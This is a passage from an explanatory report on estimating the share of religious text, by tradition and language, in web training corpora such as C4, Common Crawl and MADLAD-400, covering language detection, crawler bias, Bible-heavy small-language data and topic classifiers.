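The 5% figure covers only the sites that Similarweb could categorize, not all of C4. Similarweb could not categorize about a third of the sites, often because they had gone offline since 2019. If those sites also held a third of the tokens, community sites would make up 3.3% of C4 if none of the missing sites belonged in that category, and 37% if all of them did. The true figure is surely much closer to 3.3%. But small congregations often let a website lapse when a volunteer leaves, so the missing third may well contain a higher share of religious sites than the rest.

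### From 20 sites to 15 million

Of the 20 largest religious sites in C4, 14 (70%) are Christian. Christianity may well have the largest share of religious text in an English corpus, but we can't infer the size of that share from these 20 sites.

The top 20 religious sites hold too little of C4's text to represent its religious sites as a whole. If the top 1,000 sites of all kinds have 8% of the tokens, they average about 12.5 million tokens each. Even if all 20 religious sites were that large, together they would hold 0.16% of C4. If all religious sites made up 2% of the corpus, 92% of their text would then be on sites outside the top 20.

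Most of C4's sites are tiny. Elazar and colleagues found that the median site has 964 tokens, roughly two printed pages, and that 99% of sites have fewer than about 137,000. Software developer Simon Willison found that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the corpus. A tradition with 20,000 congregations whose websites each had 1,000 tokens would have 20 million tokens in C4, more than the average site in the top 1,000, but none of its sites would be near the top 20. Quaker Ranter's *Yes, you could type Quaker queries into the ChatGPT typing monkey* (2023) ranks Quaker websites by tokens, using the Post's search tool. Doing this for every denomination would give a much better picture, but it would require a list of each one's websites.

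Large and small sites also differ in type. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, had people label the largest sites in C4 and two later corpora, along with a random sample of 2,000 sites that appear in all three. The table gives the percentage of sites with each label and the researchers' estimate of each label's share of C4's tokens.

| Type of site | Top 2,000 sites | Random sample | Share of C4 tokens |
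|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50.0% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Encyclopedia or database | 11.1% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Organisation or personal site | 12.7% | 71.2% | 48.5% |
| Blog | 3.9% | 15.1% | 23.2% |

The last column has a margin of error of 13 points either way for organisation and personal sites, but the difference between large and small sites is far too big to be due to chance. Most websites of churches, temples and mosques would count as organisation sites, which are common among small sites and fairly rare among large ones. The biggest religious sites are therefore not typical of religious sites in general.

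The Post's 20 sites give a fair picture of who runs the biggest religious websites in C4, but they are not a random sample, and a margin of error can't correct for that. Even a random sample of 20 religious sites would leave a lot of doubt. If one of the 20 were Muslim, the true proportion of Muslim sites could be anywhere from near zero to about 25%.

### Religious text on other websites

A complete list of religious websites would still miss religious text on other sites, such as Wikipedia's article on karma, a prayer book scanned to Scribd, or a rabbi's essays on a general blogging platform. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 28% of C4's tokens, give or take 12 points, come from sites that mainly host what their users write. An auditor who labels whole sites would put all the text on such a site in one category, even if its users hold different beliefs.

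Labeling whole sites can also overcount religious text. A cathedral's website might contain concert listings, a privacy policy and a café menu, all of which would count as religious. A Catholic university's theology pages, however, would probably count as education along with the rest of its site.

A simple formula shows which of these errors matters most. Let *R* be the share of the corpus's tokens on religious websites, *p* the fraction of those tokens that are really religious, and *q* the fraction of tokens on all other websites that are religious. Then

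religious share = *R* × *p* + (1 − *R*) × *q*.

Suppose religious sites hold 3% of the tokens and 80% of their text is religious (*p* = 80%). If 1% of the text on other sites is also religious, the true share is 3.4%, close to the 3% that a website count would give. If 3% of the text on other sites is religious, the true share is 5.3%, but the website count still gives 3%. Because other sites hold nearly all the text, each extra percentage point of religious text on them adds almost a full point to the total. Raising *p* from 80% to 100% would add only 0.6 points.

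These errors may differ between traditions. If Christians publish mainly on church websites and Hindus mainly on blogs and general portals, a website count would exaggerate Christianity's lead even if every label were correct. Fixing this requires classifying individual pages rather than whole sites.

### Corpora since C4

Newer open corpora combine many snapshots of Common Crawl instead of just one. Longpre and colleagues list crawl dates from 2008 to February 2023 for RefinedWeb and from May 2020 to June 2023 for the Allen Institute's Dolma. FineWeb has nearly 100 times as many tokens as C4.

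The websites have also changed. Longpre and colleagues count 15.9 million sites in C4, 33.2 million in RefinedWeb and 45.2 million in Dolma, but only 10.1 million appear in all three. More than a third of C4's sites are missing from at least one of the other two. News sites supply an estimated 11.5% of tokens in C4 and 22.9% in Dolma, though the margins of error overlap. The Post's list of religious sites is evidence about English web text from April 2019, so an auditor would have to rank the sites again to get an equivalent list for a current model.

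## Common Crawl: inferring traditions from languages and locations

C4 holds English text from a single crawl, while newer corpora often draw on dozens of crawls and many languages. For each crawl, Common Crawl publishes the percentage of pages in each language and under each domain suffix, such as .com or .ir. These statistics are free and cover billions of pages, so auditors could use them as a convenient but imperfect proxy for traditions, counting Arabic text as Muslim or Hindi text as Hindu.

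### The published language shares

The April 2026 crawl alone has 2.19 billion pages from 43.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), according to Common Crawl (2026).

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) gives the newest language shares, from July 2026, for English, Turkish, Persian and Arabic. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' command of 30 languages, gives shares from March 2026 but leaves out Russian and Hindi. In the table below, the Russian figure comes from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) and the Hindi figure from *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset of Indian-language web pages.

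| Language | Share of pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% | July 2026 crawl |
| Russian | 6.5% | Published February 2026 |
| German | 5.98% | March 2026 crawl |
| Japanese | 5.72% | March 2026 crawl |
| Chinese | 4.99% | March 2026 crawl |
| Spanish | 4.66% | March 2026 crawl |
| French | 4.61% | March 2026 crawl |
| Turkish | 1.35% | July 2026 crawl |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | March 2026 crawl |
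| Persian | 0.70% | July 2026 crawl |
| Arabic | 0.65% | July 2026 crawl |
| Hindi | about 0.2% | Published March 2026 |
| Tamil | 0.049% | March 2026 crawl |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | March 2026 crawl |

These shares are far from proportional to the number of speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* puts Arabic at 4.1% of the world's speakers and 0.7% of pages, and Russian at 3.1% of speakers and 6.5% of pages. Russian therefore has about twelve times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

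Language shares also depend on whether one counts sites, pages or tokens. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of sites whose language it could identify, well above English's share of Common Crawl pages. Mortazavi and colleagues point out that neither figure is a share of tokens.

The shares change again when developers turn the crawl into a corpus. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on the first version of the Swiss model, lists the languages of FineWeb2, which leaves out English. Chinese makes up 12.66% of FineWeb2's documents, but only about 8.5% of the non-English pages in the March 2026 crawl. Different crawls and a different language detector may explain some of this gap. The Apertus developers then kept only the top 10% or 33% of documents, by quality score, in each of 20 large languages, including Arabic. In other languages, such as Swahili, they sampled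 documents at random, so a sermon's quality score did not affect whether it stayed in the corpus.

### How a page gets its language label

Since August 2018, Common Crawl has labelled pages with Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), which can identify 160 languages. For most alphabets, CLD2 breaks the text into sequences of four letters and compares how common each one is in every language it knows. It chooses the language with the highest total:

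score(language) = sum over sequences of log P(sequence | language).

Suppose "yang", a very common word in Indonesian, accounts for one in 200 sequences in Indonesian text and one in 100,000 in English. Each time it appears, the odds that the page is Indonesian rather than English rise by a factor of 500. But "yang" is just as common in Malay, so it hardly helps to tell Indonesian from Malay. Where only one major language uses a script, as with Thai, the script is enough to identify the language.

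CLD2 can list up to three languages for a page, but the published shares count only the first. A page that quotes a chapter of the Quran in Arabic and follows it with a long English commentary counts as English. Hindi typed in Latin letters is probably easy to miss, and a page in a language outside the 160 that CLD2 recognizes can't be labeled correctly. Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer, Tigrinya and Assamese.

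Mislabelled pages from large languages can also distort the figures for small ones. If CLD2 labelled one in 10,000 English pages as Tagalog, the false pages would equal about 40% of Tagalog's published share.

Newer language detectors also disagree with each other. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, in which one detector found 506.8 million English articles and another found 521.3 million. The difference is only 3% of the English total, but it is about 1.1% of the collection, which is larger than Arabic's share of Common Crawl's pages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of web text in 109 languages that researchers can use to measure errors like these.

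### Which pages the crawler visits

Even a perfect detector could only classify the pages Common Crawl collected, which its crawler does not pick at random. In past announcements, Common Crawl listed its starting points as the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, samples from sitemaps, and addresses in 130 less-represented languages.

Stefan Baack's 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation explains that Common Crawl prioritizes domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from others. Each other domain adds 1/*d* to the score of a domain *x*, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path to *x*, or adds nothing if there is no path. Baack argues that this ranking makes communities with little presence online less likely to be included.

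A diocese whose parishes, schools and charities all link to one another would rank high on this measure. An independent temple with the same amount of text but few incoming links would rank lower, and the crawler would be less likely to fetch its pages. The crawler also follows robots.txt and avoids overloading any one server, which limits how much it fetches from very large sites. The most prominent sites therefore tend to have fewer pages in the crawl than their rank would suggest.

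In December 2024, Common Crawl wrote that its data had always been biased towards English, and it asked volunteers to suggest sites in other languages. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed over 4,700 addresses. These addresses could make a real difference to a language with few known sites, but they can't change the overall balance of a crawl with 43 million hosts much.

Changes in crawling can also look like changes in the web. In Common Crawl's yearly statistics, the .uk suffix fell from 2.38% of pages in 2021 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024. The shares for Australia's and Brazil's suffixes also fell and recovered in those years. All three countries register many sites under a second suffix, such as .co.uk, so a technical change in the crawler seems more likely than a mass deletion of pages. An auditor using the 2023 crawls would probably have found much less text from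 the Church of England than one using the 2021 or 2024 crawls.

### From languages to traditions

To turn language shares into a tradition's share, an auditor needs two numbers for each language. Let *s*ₗ be the share of pages in language *l*, and let *t*ₗ be the fraction of those pages that belong to, or are about, the tradition. Then

tradition's share = sum over languages of *s*ₗ × *t*ₗ.

The formula is correct. Common Crawl publishes an estimate of *s*ₗ but not of *t*ₗ, and its language statistics are consistent with any value of *t*ₗ from zero to one.

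Islam is an example because several large languages have mostly Muslim speakers. Arabic, Persian, Turkish and Indonesian together make up 3.80% of pages, using the July figures for the first three and the March figure for Indonesian. Pages about Islam in these languages are therefore between 0% and 3.80% of Common Crawl. For all languages together, the bounds are 0% and 100%, because the statistics would be the same whether none of the pages or all of them were about Islam.

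Useful bounds require assumptions about *t*ₗ. The low and high values in this table are invented, but none of them is absurd.

| Pages in | Share of Common Crawl | Fraction about Islam (low to high) | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish and Indonesian | 3.80% | 3% to 15% | 0.11% to 0.57% |
| English | 40.58% | 0.1% to 1.5% | 0.04% to 0.61% |
| All other languages | 55.62% | 0.05% to 0.5% | 0.03% to 0.28% |
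| Total | 100% | | 0.18% to 1.46% |

The highest total is eight times the lowest. The bounds are even less informative about which languages the text is in. The four languages supply 11% of the pages about Islam if the fraction is low in them and high everywhere else, and 89% if the reverse is true. English has so many pages that a small change in its fraction can change the total by more than all the Arabic text in the crawl.

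An independent measure of the total would narrow the range somewhat. Suppose a topic classifier found that 0.5% of all pages were about Islam. Then at most 13% of the pages in the four languages could be about Islam, because any higher share would put those pages alone above the 0.5% total. By the same reasoning, the upper bound for English pages would be 1.2%. Both lower bounds would still be zero.

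A common shortcut is to replace *t*ₗ with the share of a language's speakers who belong to the tradition. If 90% of the speakers of the four languages were Muslim, this would give Islam 3.4% of Common Crawl from those languages alone, more than twice the highest total in the table. At best, the 3.4% estimates text *by* Muslims, including text unrelated to religion, such as phone reviews and football reports. The shortcut also assumes that Muslims write as much online as other speakers of the same languages.

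This is a case of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from figures for the groups they belong to. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. American states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, but immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, because they tended to settle in states where more of the other residents could read. Similarly, most speakers of a language can be Muslim while most of its web pages come from shops, newspapers and government offices.

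The people who publish in a language may also be very different from the people who speak it. State media supplied only 0.2% to 0.5% of the English pages in FineWeb in crawls from 2013 to mid-2020, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), but their share could be far higher in a language whose speakers have few websites of their own. Most Uyghurs are Muslims, but that is not a good reason to count a state news agency's Uyghur articles as Muslim text.

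Other speakers write mostly in a second language. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, many of them Catholic, but accounts for only 0.010% of pages. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, accounts for 0.038%, or roughly 800 times as many pages per speaker. Burkert and colleagues explain Tagalog's low share by the dominance of English on the Philippine web. A language-based count would therefore classify most Filipino Catholic writing as English. If the auditor then assigned English text by the religions of Britain or America, some of that writing would be counted as Protestant.

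### Suffix, server and author

Location seems to avoid this problem, since it could separate English pages by Filipinos from those by Americans. The domain suffix is the easiest evidence of location to collect, and Common Crawl groups suffixes by continent. The figures for 2026 cover crawls up to March.

| Suffix | Share of pages, 2010 | Share of pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 74.96% | 44.95% |
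| .org | 7.14% | 5.52% |
| European | 9.53% | 29.70% |
| Asian | 1.78% | 8.89% |
| South American | 0.98% | 2.97% |
| African | 0.13% | 0.61% |

Country suffixes have become much more common, but .com, .net and .org still account for half of all pages. These pages can't be treated as American, because anyone in the world can register those domains. W3Techs found that only 67.5% of .com sites with a known language use English, and many of the English sites are surely based outside the United States.

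A web address's country suffix does not reliably show where a page comes from either. Registrars sell Anguilla's suffix, .ai, to technology companies and Tuvalu's, .tv, to video sites. Common Crawl's detailed table for its March 2025 crawl lists 1.98 million pages under .ai, 5.2 million under .tv, and 1.59 million under Nigeria's .ng. Counting by suffix would attribute more pages to Anguilla, which has fewer than 20,000 people, than to Nigeria.

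Country suffixes and languages can give very different shares. Hindi makes up about 0.2% of Common Crawl pages, while India's suffix, .in, made up 0.65% of addresses in March 2025. Even if every Hindi page were on an .in site, about two-thirds of .in pages would have to be in other languages. Persian, by contrast, makes up 0.70% of pages, nearly double the 0.38% of addresses under Iran's .ir, so a large part of Persian text must be on other suffixes. Some of it probably comes from Iranians abroad, who may differ in religion from those at home. These figures come from different crawls, but the difference in dates is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

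Counting addresses instead of hosts can reverse the order of two countries. In the March 2025 crawl, China's suffix had a larger share of hosts than Japan's (2.14% against 1.74%) but a smaller share of addresses (1.03% against 2.16%), because the crawler collected far more pages from the average Japanese site.

Server location, which Dodge and colleagues used for C4, measures where a site is hosted, which can differ from both the country its suffix suggests and the country where its author lives. A Coptic Orthodox priest who moved from Cairo to Toronto might write in Arabic on a .org site hosted in Virginia. The suffix gives no country, and the server location would place him in the United States instead of Canada. An auditor who went by language would probably guess Egypt and count his sermons as Muslim.

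### What site owners write about themselves

The priest's "about" page would very likely mention his church and where he lives. *AboutMe* uses 10.3 million self-descriptions from such pages in Common Crawl to study who wrote the text in English web corpora. The researchers extracted each site's topic, the roles people gave themselves, such as their occupation, and the places they connected themselves with. They then applied ten filters that developers use to select English or high-quality text, and compared how many sites of each kind passed.

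Some of the quality filters favoured certain subjects regardless of how well the pages were written. The language filters should have kept all the English pages, but they dropped more from some parts of the world than from others. A filter that does this could shift the balance between traditions without taking religion into account. If it discarded a fifth of English pages from India and almost none from the United States, for example, it would remove far more writing by Hindus than by Baptists, and an auditor who saw only the finished corpus could not detect the loss.

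The researchers grouped the sites by vocabulary, and one group's most typical words include "god" and "church". This group made up 1.7% of the sites before filtering. One filter kept 93% of the group, slightly more than it kept of all sites, which raised the group's share to 1.8%. Because "church" is one of its typical words, the group is probably mostly Christian, and some mosque and temple sites may be in other groups. The 1.7% therefore can't be divided between traditions or taken as the total share of religious sites.

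Roles would be better evidence, because words like "pastor", "imam" and "rabbi" usually identify a tradition. An auditor could search the self-descriptions for these titles, check a sample by hand, and see how each filter treats the sites of each tradition's clergy. This would still miss people who don't write in English and most lay believers, who have no reason to mention their religion on, for example, a page about their plumbing business.

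### A ceiling on untranslated text

Apart from detection errors, a language's share of pages sets an upper limit on the share of religious pages in that language. If 0.65% of pages are in Arabic, then pages of Islamic law, sermons and commentary in Arabic can't be more than 0.65% of the crawl. For devotional pages in Tamil, the limit is 0.049%, or 490,000 pages in every billion. In an English-only corpus, the limit for both is close to zero.

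The ceiling applies to pages whose main language is Arabic, so it doesn't cover Arabic verses on a mostly English page. It limits the share of pages rather than tokens, and if Arabic pages had twice as many tokens as the average page, their share of tokens would be about 1.3%. A developer's final mix can raise or lower the ceiling, as the sampling for Apertus did.

A language's share of the crawl is a ceiling on the share that any one tradition could contribute in that language, but it also counts translations and text from other traditions. Arabic pages, for example, include machine-translated English product listings, Arabic Bibles, and the writing of Arab Christians and atheists. For a large language, the ceiling may be many times higher than the true share of any one tradition's text. The two can be much closer in languages with very little text online, where translated scripture is sometimes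 a large part of what a crawler finds.

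## Corpora in small languages: when scripture is much of the text

Most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have very little text online. Many speakers use one language at home and write in another, as Filipinos often do with English. A missionary organisation can still translate the Bible and post it online, even if speakers publish nothing themselves. If a language has few blogs or news sites, that translation can contain more text than all of them combined.

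### Why the text is so often Christian

Bible translation is a large and organised enterprise. SIL International, an American organisation that translates the Bible, also maintains infrastructure that academic linguists depend on, according to Hutchinson. The most endangered languages are the least likely to get SIL's attention, so some of the smallest languages may have no Bible. Other religions often leave less text in small languages. Muslims, for example, usually recite the Quran in Arabic, whatever they speak at home.

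One book can make up a large share of these corpora because they are so small. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google corpus of 419 languages, drawn from every Common Crawl snapshot up to August 2022. After cleaning, the median language has about 73,000 sentences. A Protestant Bible has about 31,000 verses, most of them roughly a sentence long, so one complete Bible would make up over 40% of a corpus that size. Many languages have more than one translation, which would raise the share further.

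The religious share of such a corpus is a poor guide to the religion of the people who speak the language. Suppose a language has 50,000 speakers, of whom 1,000 are Christian, and 73,000 sentences of text, of which 31,000 are from the Bible. At least 42% of the text is Christian, but only 2% of the speakers are. An auditor who used either percentage to estimate the other would be off by a factor of at least 21.

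### JW300

Like the Bible, the writings of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination with roughly nine million active members, have been translated into hundreds of languages. JW300, the dataset mentioned earlier, contains text from their website, mostly from the magazines *Awake!* and *Watchtower*. Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić released it in 2019. It has about 100,000 sentences per language, which is more text than MADLAD-400 has in its median language, although the comparison is loose because the Witnesses probably publish more in larger languages.

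Researchers value JW300 for training translation software because its articles are translations of one another. The magazines also discuss present-day life in modern prose, so they contain many words that the Bible lacks. But they discuss it from the standpoint of a single denomination. A model that learns a language's words for "marriage" or "medicine" mainly from *Awake!* learns them from articles that may also teach the Witnesses' views on those subjects.

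JW300 also covers fewer languages than its labels suggest, so an auditor who counted its language codes would overstate how many languages the Witnesses' text represents. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found that 48 of JW300's 417 codes were for sign languages but labelled ordinary written text, mostly in English or Spanish. In one file, the "Zambian Sign Language" half was a copy of the English half. This probably happened because the original web pages had videos with sign-language interpretation. Another 12 codes looked like varieties of Javanese because they began with "jw", the old code for that language.

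### What readers found in 205 corpora

Kreutzer and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether multilingual web datasets contain usable text. They recruited 51 volunteers, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, and took samples from 205 corpora in five public datasets. Each corpus was the text for one language or, in datasets of translations, one pair of languages. The volunteers read 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if the corpus had fewer than 100.

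The volunteers labelled each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as a string of product codes. For translations, they could also mark a pair of sentences as a mistranslation. Short phrases and boilerplate counted as correct. The volunteers flagged offensive and pornographic text separately. The table gives the average result with every language weighted equally, then the percentage of correct lines with larger languages weighted more heavily.

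| Dataset | Corpora read | Correct | Mistranslated | Wrong language | Not language | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | n/a | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | n/a | 16% | 11% | 93% |

In 87 of the 205 corpora, fewer than half of the lines were correct, and in 15 none were. Weighting by size hides most of these failures in OSCAR and mC4, because English makes up 43% and 36% of their sentences, respectively.

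The audit gives no figure for religious text because it had no label for it. A verse of Genesis and a weather report in good Yoruba would both count as correct. But the audit does show why an auditor should check the language before counting religious text. Much of mC4's Shona text was Kinyarwanda, and much of its Hawaiian text was Twi, a language of Ghana. Any sermons in that mislabeled Twi text would reflect publishing in Ghana.

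Noise also affects the religious share. If a corpus is 30% scripture, 30% other good text and 40% noise, removing all the noise raises the share of scripture to 50%. Translators take great care over scripture, so it probably survives such cleaning better than most web text in small languages. Cleaning can remove most of a corpus. In MADLAD-400, it cut the median number of documents per language from 27,000 to 1,700.

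### What the MADLAD-400 audit says about religion

Kudugunta and colleagues used Kreutzer and colleagues' method but also recorded religious text. For each of the 498 languages in a preliminary version of the corpus, one of the paper's first two authors read 20 documents and wrote comments. They divided the languages partly by which scripts each could read, and they didn't speak most of the languages.

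The paper notes "significant amounts" of Bible text in 141 languages, Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 and Latter-day Saints text in two. A language could be in more than one group, so between 141 and 180 languages (28% to 36% of the total) had a significant amount of at least one kind. It adds that in a significant fraction of the languages, the documents were mostly or entirely religious, but the summary doesn't give a separate number for these languages.

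These are counts of languages, so they can't be converted into a share of text. "Significant" has no stated threshold, and 20 documents are too few for a precise estimate in any one language. The instructions also made such comments optional, and their example of something worth noting was a corpus made up entirely of Bible text. Some languages with a good deal of scripture may therefore have gone unrecorded.

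People who don't know a language can still recognise a Bible in it by its verse numbers and familiar names. They can also search for a sentence online and look at the site it came from, as Kreutzer and colleagues recommend. In a test on part of CCAligned, volunteers who didn't know a language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. Spotting a Bible chapter is probably easier than judging whether a line is correct, but spotting a Buddhist sermon or a commentary on Islamic law might be much harder. The audit is therefore better evidence that Christian scripture is common than that other religious text is rare.

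Hutchinson notes that the audit didn't report significant amounts of Quran text in any language. But the Quran appears in a separate collection of translated sentences that Kudugunta and colleagues compiled from public datasets. They tried filtering that collection with lists of toxic words and found the filter unusable in most cases. The lists included "mercy", "purity" and *kafir* (unbeliever), which all occur in the Quran translations. If they had applied the filter without checking, it would have removed Quran verses for using ordinary religious vocabulary, much as C4's blocklist removed pages about marriage.

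Both audits are several years old, but anyone can download a newer corpus such as FineWeb2 and use a program to measure how much of it is scripture, instead of relying on 20 documents per language. The program could search for text from existing Bible translations and use verse numbers to help find translations it doesn't have. The result should also roughly hold for Apertus's training text in the smaller languages that its developers sampled at random.

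### A large share of a very small corpus

Scripture can make up most of the text in many languages and still be a tiny part of the whole corpus. In MADLAD-400, the median language has 1.2 million tokens, so the smaller half of the languages have at most about 250 million tokens in total, or 0.009% of the corpus's 2.8 trillion. Even if all of those tokens came from the Bible, they would barely change a count over the whole corpus.

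Developers often repeat text in small languages so that a model learns them better. Kudugunta and colleagues trained a translation model on 250 billion tokens, repeating any one language's text up to ten times. At that limit, the smaller half of the languages could supply 2.5 billion tokens, which is still only 1% of the training text but more than a hundred times their share of the corpus.

English web pages contribute far more Christian text to a model's training data than all of these languages together. The share of Christian text within a small language matters more to its speakers, because the model learned the language's vocabulary and phrasing mostly from that text. An auditor should report both the total and the share within each language. Averaging the shares with equal weight for every language would make the corpus look much more religious than it is, while a total alone would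 hide the languages that have little other text.

### Testing speech models for religious language

A model that learns a language from scripture might start to sound like scripture. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues at Meta tested for this in speech recognition in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023). They built their main dataset from recordings of people reading the New Testament. It has 44,700 hours of speech with matching text in 1,107 languages, cut into verses of about 12 seconds each.

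To look for bias, they first needed a list of suspect words in each language. They couldn't find speakers of most of the languages, so they built the lists automatically. A word went on the list if it was at least twice as frequent in the New Testament data as in Common Crawl:

frequency in New Testament data ÷ frequency in Common Crawl ≥ 2.

They then compared models trained on the New Testament readings with models trained on FLEURS, which consists of recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles. In 51 languages, both kinds of model transcribed the same FLEURS recordings, which neither had seen in training. The researchers calculated the percentage of words in each model's transcripts that were on the list.

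The New Testament models used about 70 more listed words in every 10,000 on average. In many languages there was no difference, and the listed words were much rarer in the transcripts than in the New Testament data. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the models are only slightly biased.

The word lists make this figure hard to interpret, because many of the words aren't religious. The English list included "you", "that" and "they". A Mongolian speaker judged most of the suspect Mongolian words to be ordinary vocabulary. Only two of the Persian words were religious, "Jesus" and a word for "spirit" or "ghost". The New Testament model produced these in four places, and the FLEURS model never did. The New Testament model also wrote the Persian word for "hand" 15 times more often than the FLEURS model. In English, the two models produced "Jesus" equally often and never produced "Christ" or "Lord".

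Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that their method has low precision, meaning many of the words it picks out are false alarms. Much of the 0.7 points may therefore have nothing to do with religion. But users would notice some errors that hardly affect the average, such as four mentions of Jesus or a spirit in a transcript about football.

The test also left out most of the languages where the problem is likely to be worst. It required Wikipedia recordings and a reasonable amount of Common Crawl text, so it covered 51 of the 1,107 languages. It couldn't include a language whose only sizeable text is the New Testament, because there would be no ordinary text to compare with the scripture.

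### Why the result may not apply to chatbots

A speech recogniser has to write down what someone said, so the recording corrects many of its habits. The textbook formula for speech recognition makes this clear:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words).

The first factor on the right measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how likely the words are in general. Training on scripture can distort the second factor. Suppose it makes that factor 20 times larger for "Lord" than for "load" in some sentence, but "load" fits the recording 1,000 times better. The model still rates "load" as 50 times more likely overall.

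A chatbot has no recording to correct it. It picks each word according to how likely that word is to follow the text so far, so a 20-to-one preference for "Lord" would directly affect its answer. The prompt limits what it writes, but a question such as "How should I treat my brother?" allows far more possible responses than a recording does. The bias could also affect the advice itself. A model could avoid every word on Pratap and colleagues' list and still recommend forgiveness because most of the advice in its training text for that language came from the Gospels.

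None of this shows that text generators have a strong religious bias in small languages. They are also trained on text in larger languages, which may supply most of their information about the world. A proper test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes scripture in the small language, then compare their answers to everyday questions. Tests on Bible verses can't replace this comparison, because a model that had learned only biblical language could do well on them. Hutchinson describes a project by Imani and colleagues that extended language models to 500 languages and evaluated them partly by how well they retrieved sentences from the Bible.

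### Sacred text as data

Hutchinson's main concern is ethical. He argues that researchers treat scripture as a convenient supply of sentences and overlook that it is sacred to believers, and that missionaries often translated it to win converts. He searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on language technology, and found between 1,920 and 3,890 results for "Bible", depending on the search run, against at most 51 for "Vedas" and seven for "Tripitaka", the Buddhist canon. Papers that describe the Bible mostly call it available, convenient, large and multilingual. He examined 88 papers that mention the Bible, and 48% of them involved at least one Indigenous language.

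He sets out questions that he thinks researchers should answer, rather than calling for a ban on religious texts. Some are about consequences, such as whether buying translations from a missionary organisation helps fund more missionary work. Others are about how the text was produced, including whether the right people took part in the translation and were paid fairly. He also asks researchers to state their own religious position and to talk to the communities affected, because he doubts that anyone can judge these matters without being influenced by their own background.

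The most serious charge Hutchinson discusses is the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua's argument that Christian and Muslim missions have amounted to cultural genocide against Indigenous peoples. Hutchinson thinks this is valid in some cases but perhaps too strong in others, because communities have also adapted the new religions for their own purposes. Some have used Bible translations to keep a threatened language alive, and the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missions' Christianity.

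Pratap and colleagues consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians wouldn't consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. Pratap and colleagues add that the same isn't true of all religious texts, and give the Quran as an example because it was originally not supposed to be translated. The ethicists' advice deals with possible offence to Christians, but Hutchinson worries mainly about people who speak the language and may never have wanted the translation, and Christian ethicists can't answer for them.

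For many languages, though, researchers have little besides scripture to use. Without the New Testament recordings, Meta's project would have had no matching speech and text for most of its 1,107 languages. Speech technology covered only about 100 languages at the time, and Pratap and colleagues warn that this limited coverage may contribute to the disappearance of the languages left out. Refusing to use scripture could therefore harm some of the communities that Hutchinson wants to protect. He responds that researchers often assert these benefits and should check them against what each community needs.

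The reply is fairly convincing for speech recognition, where the speaker chooses the words. It is weaker for a chatbot that gives advice, since the source of the text may affect the advice. In either case, scarcity doesn't settle whether a developer may use the text. Masakhane, a grassroots project for African language technology, trained translation models on JW300 until it received legal advice in 2023 that this breached copyright. It then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused.

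## Topic classifiers: the religion category in WebOrganizer and Essential-Web

A program that searches for known Bible translations may find most of the religious text in a small language. But much religious writing in English, such as parish newsletters, conversion stories and arguments about whether God exists, quotes no scripture. To count it, researchers have to judge each page by its subject, and because there are billions of pages, they train topic classifiers to do it.

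Two open projects have labelled English web text this way. WebOrganizer sorts pages into 24 topics, one of which is religion. Essential-Web gives each page a subject code like those on library books. Both teams wanted to help developers pick training data that improves a model's test scores, and neither designed its categories to count moral traditions.

### How WebOrganizer labels a page

To draw up the topics in *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) started from existing lists of web subjects, including a volunteer-run directory and Google's advertising categories. They then asked a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, to apply their draft topics to sample pages, and revised the definitions after reviewing its answers. They wanted a short list in which every topic had a reasonable amount of text, so they merged rare subjects into larger ones, such as mathematics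 into Science & Technology. A second list of 24 formats, such as personal blogs and news articles, describes a page's style and purpose.

To label a page, the researchers gave the large model its web address, up to 50,000 characters of its text and the 24 topic definitions. They told it to choose the topic that best described the page, or the most prominent one if several applied, and gave it five worked examples of how to settle difficult cases. They shuffled the topics for each page because language models can favour an option for its position in a list. Each topic had a letter from A to X, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. For example, a page might get 70% for Religion, 25% for History and 5% for everything else.

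Llama-3.1-405B is far too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Their classifier has 140 million parameters, compared with the large model's 405 billion. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by a cheaper Llama model, then on 80,000 labelled by the large one. The training target in both stages was the probability the Llama model gave each topic, not only the most likely topic. The classifier can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so it presumably classifies a book posted as one page from its opening chapters.

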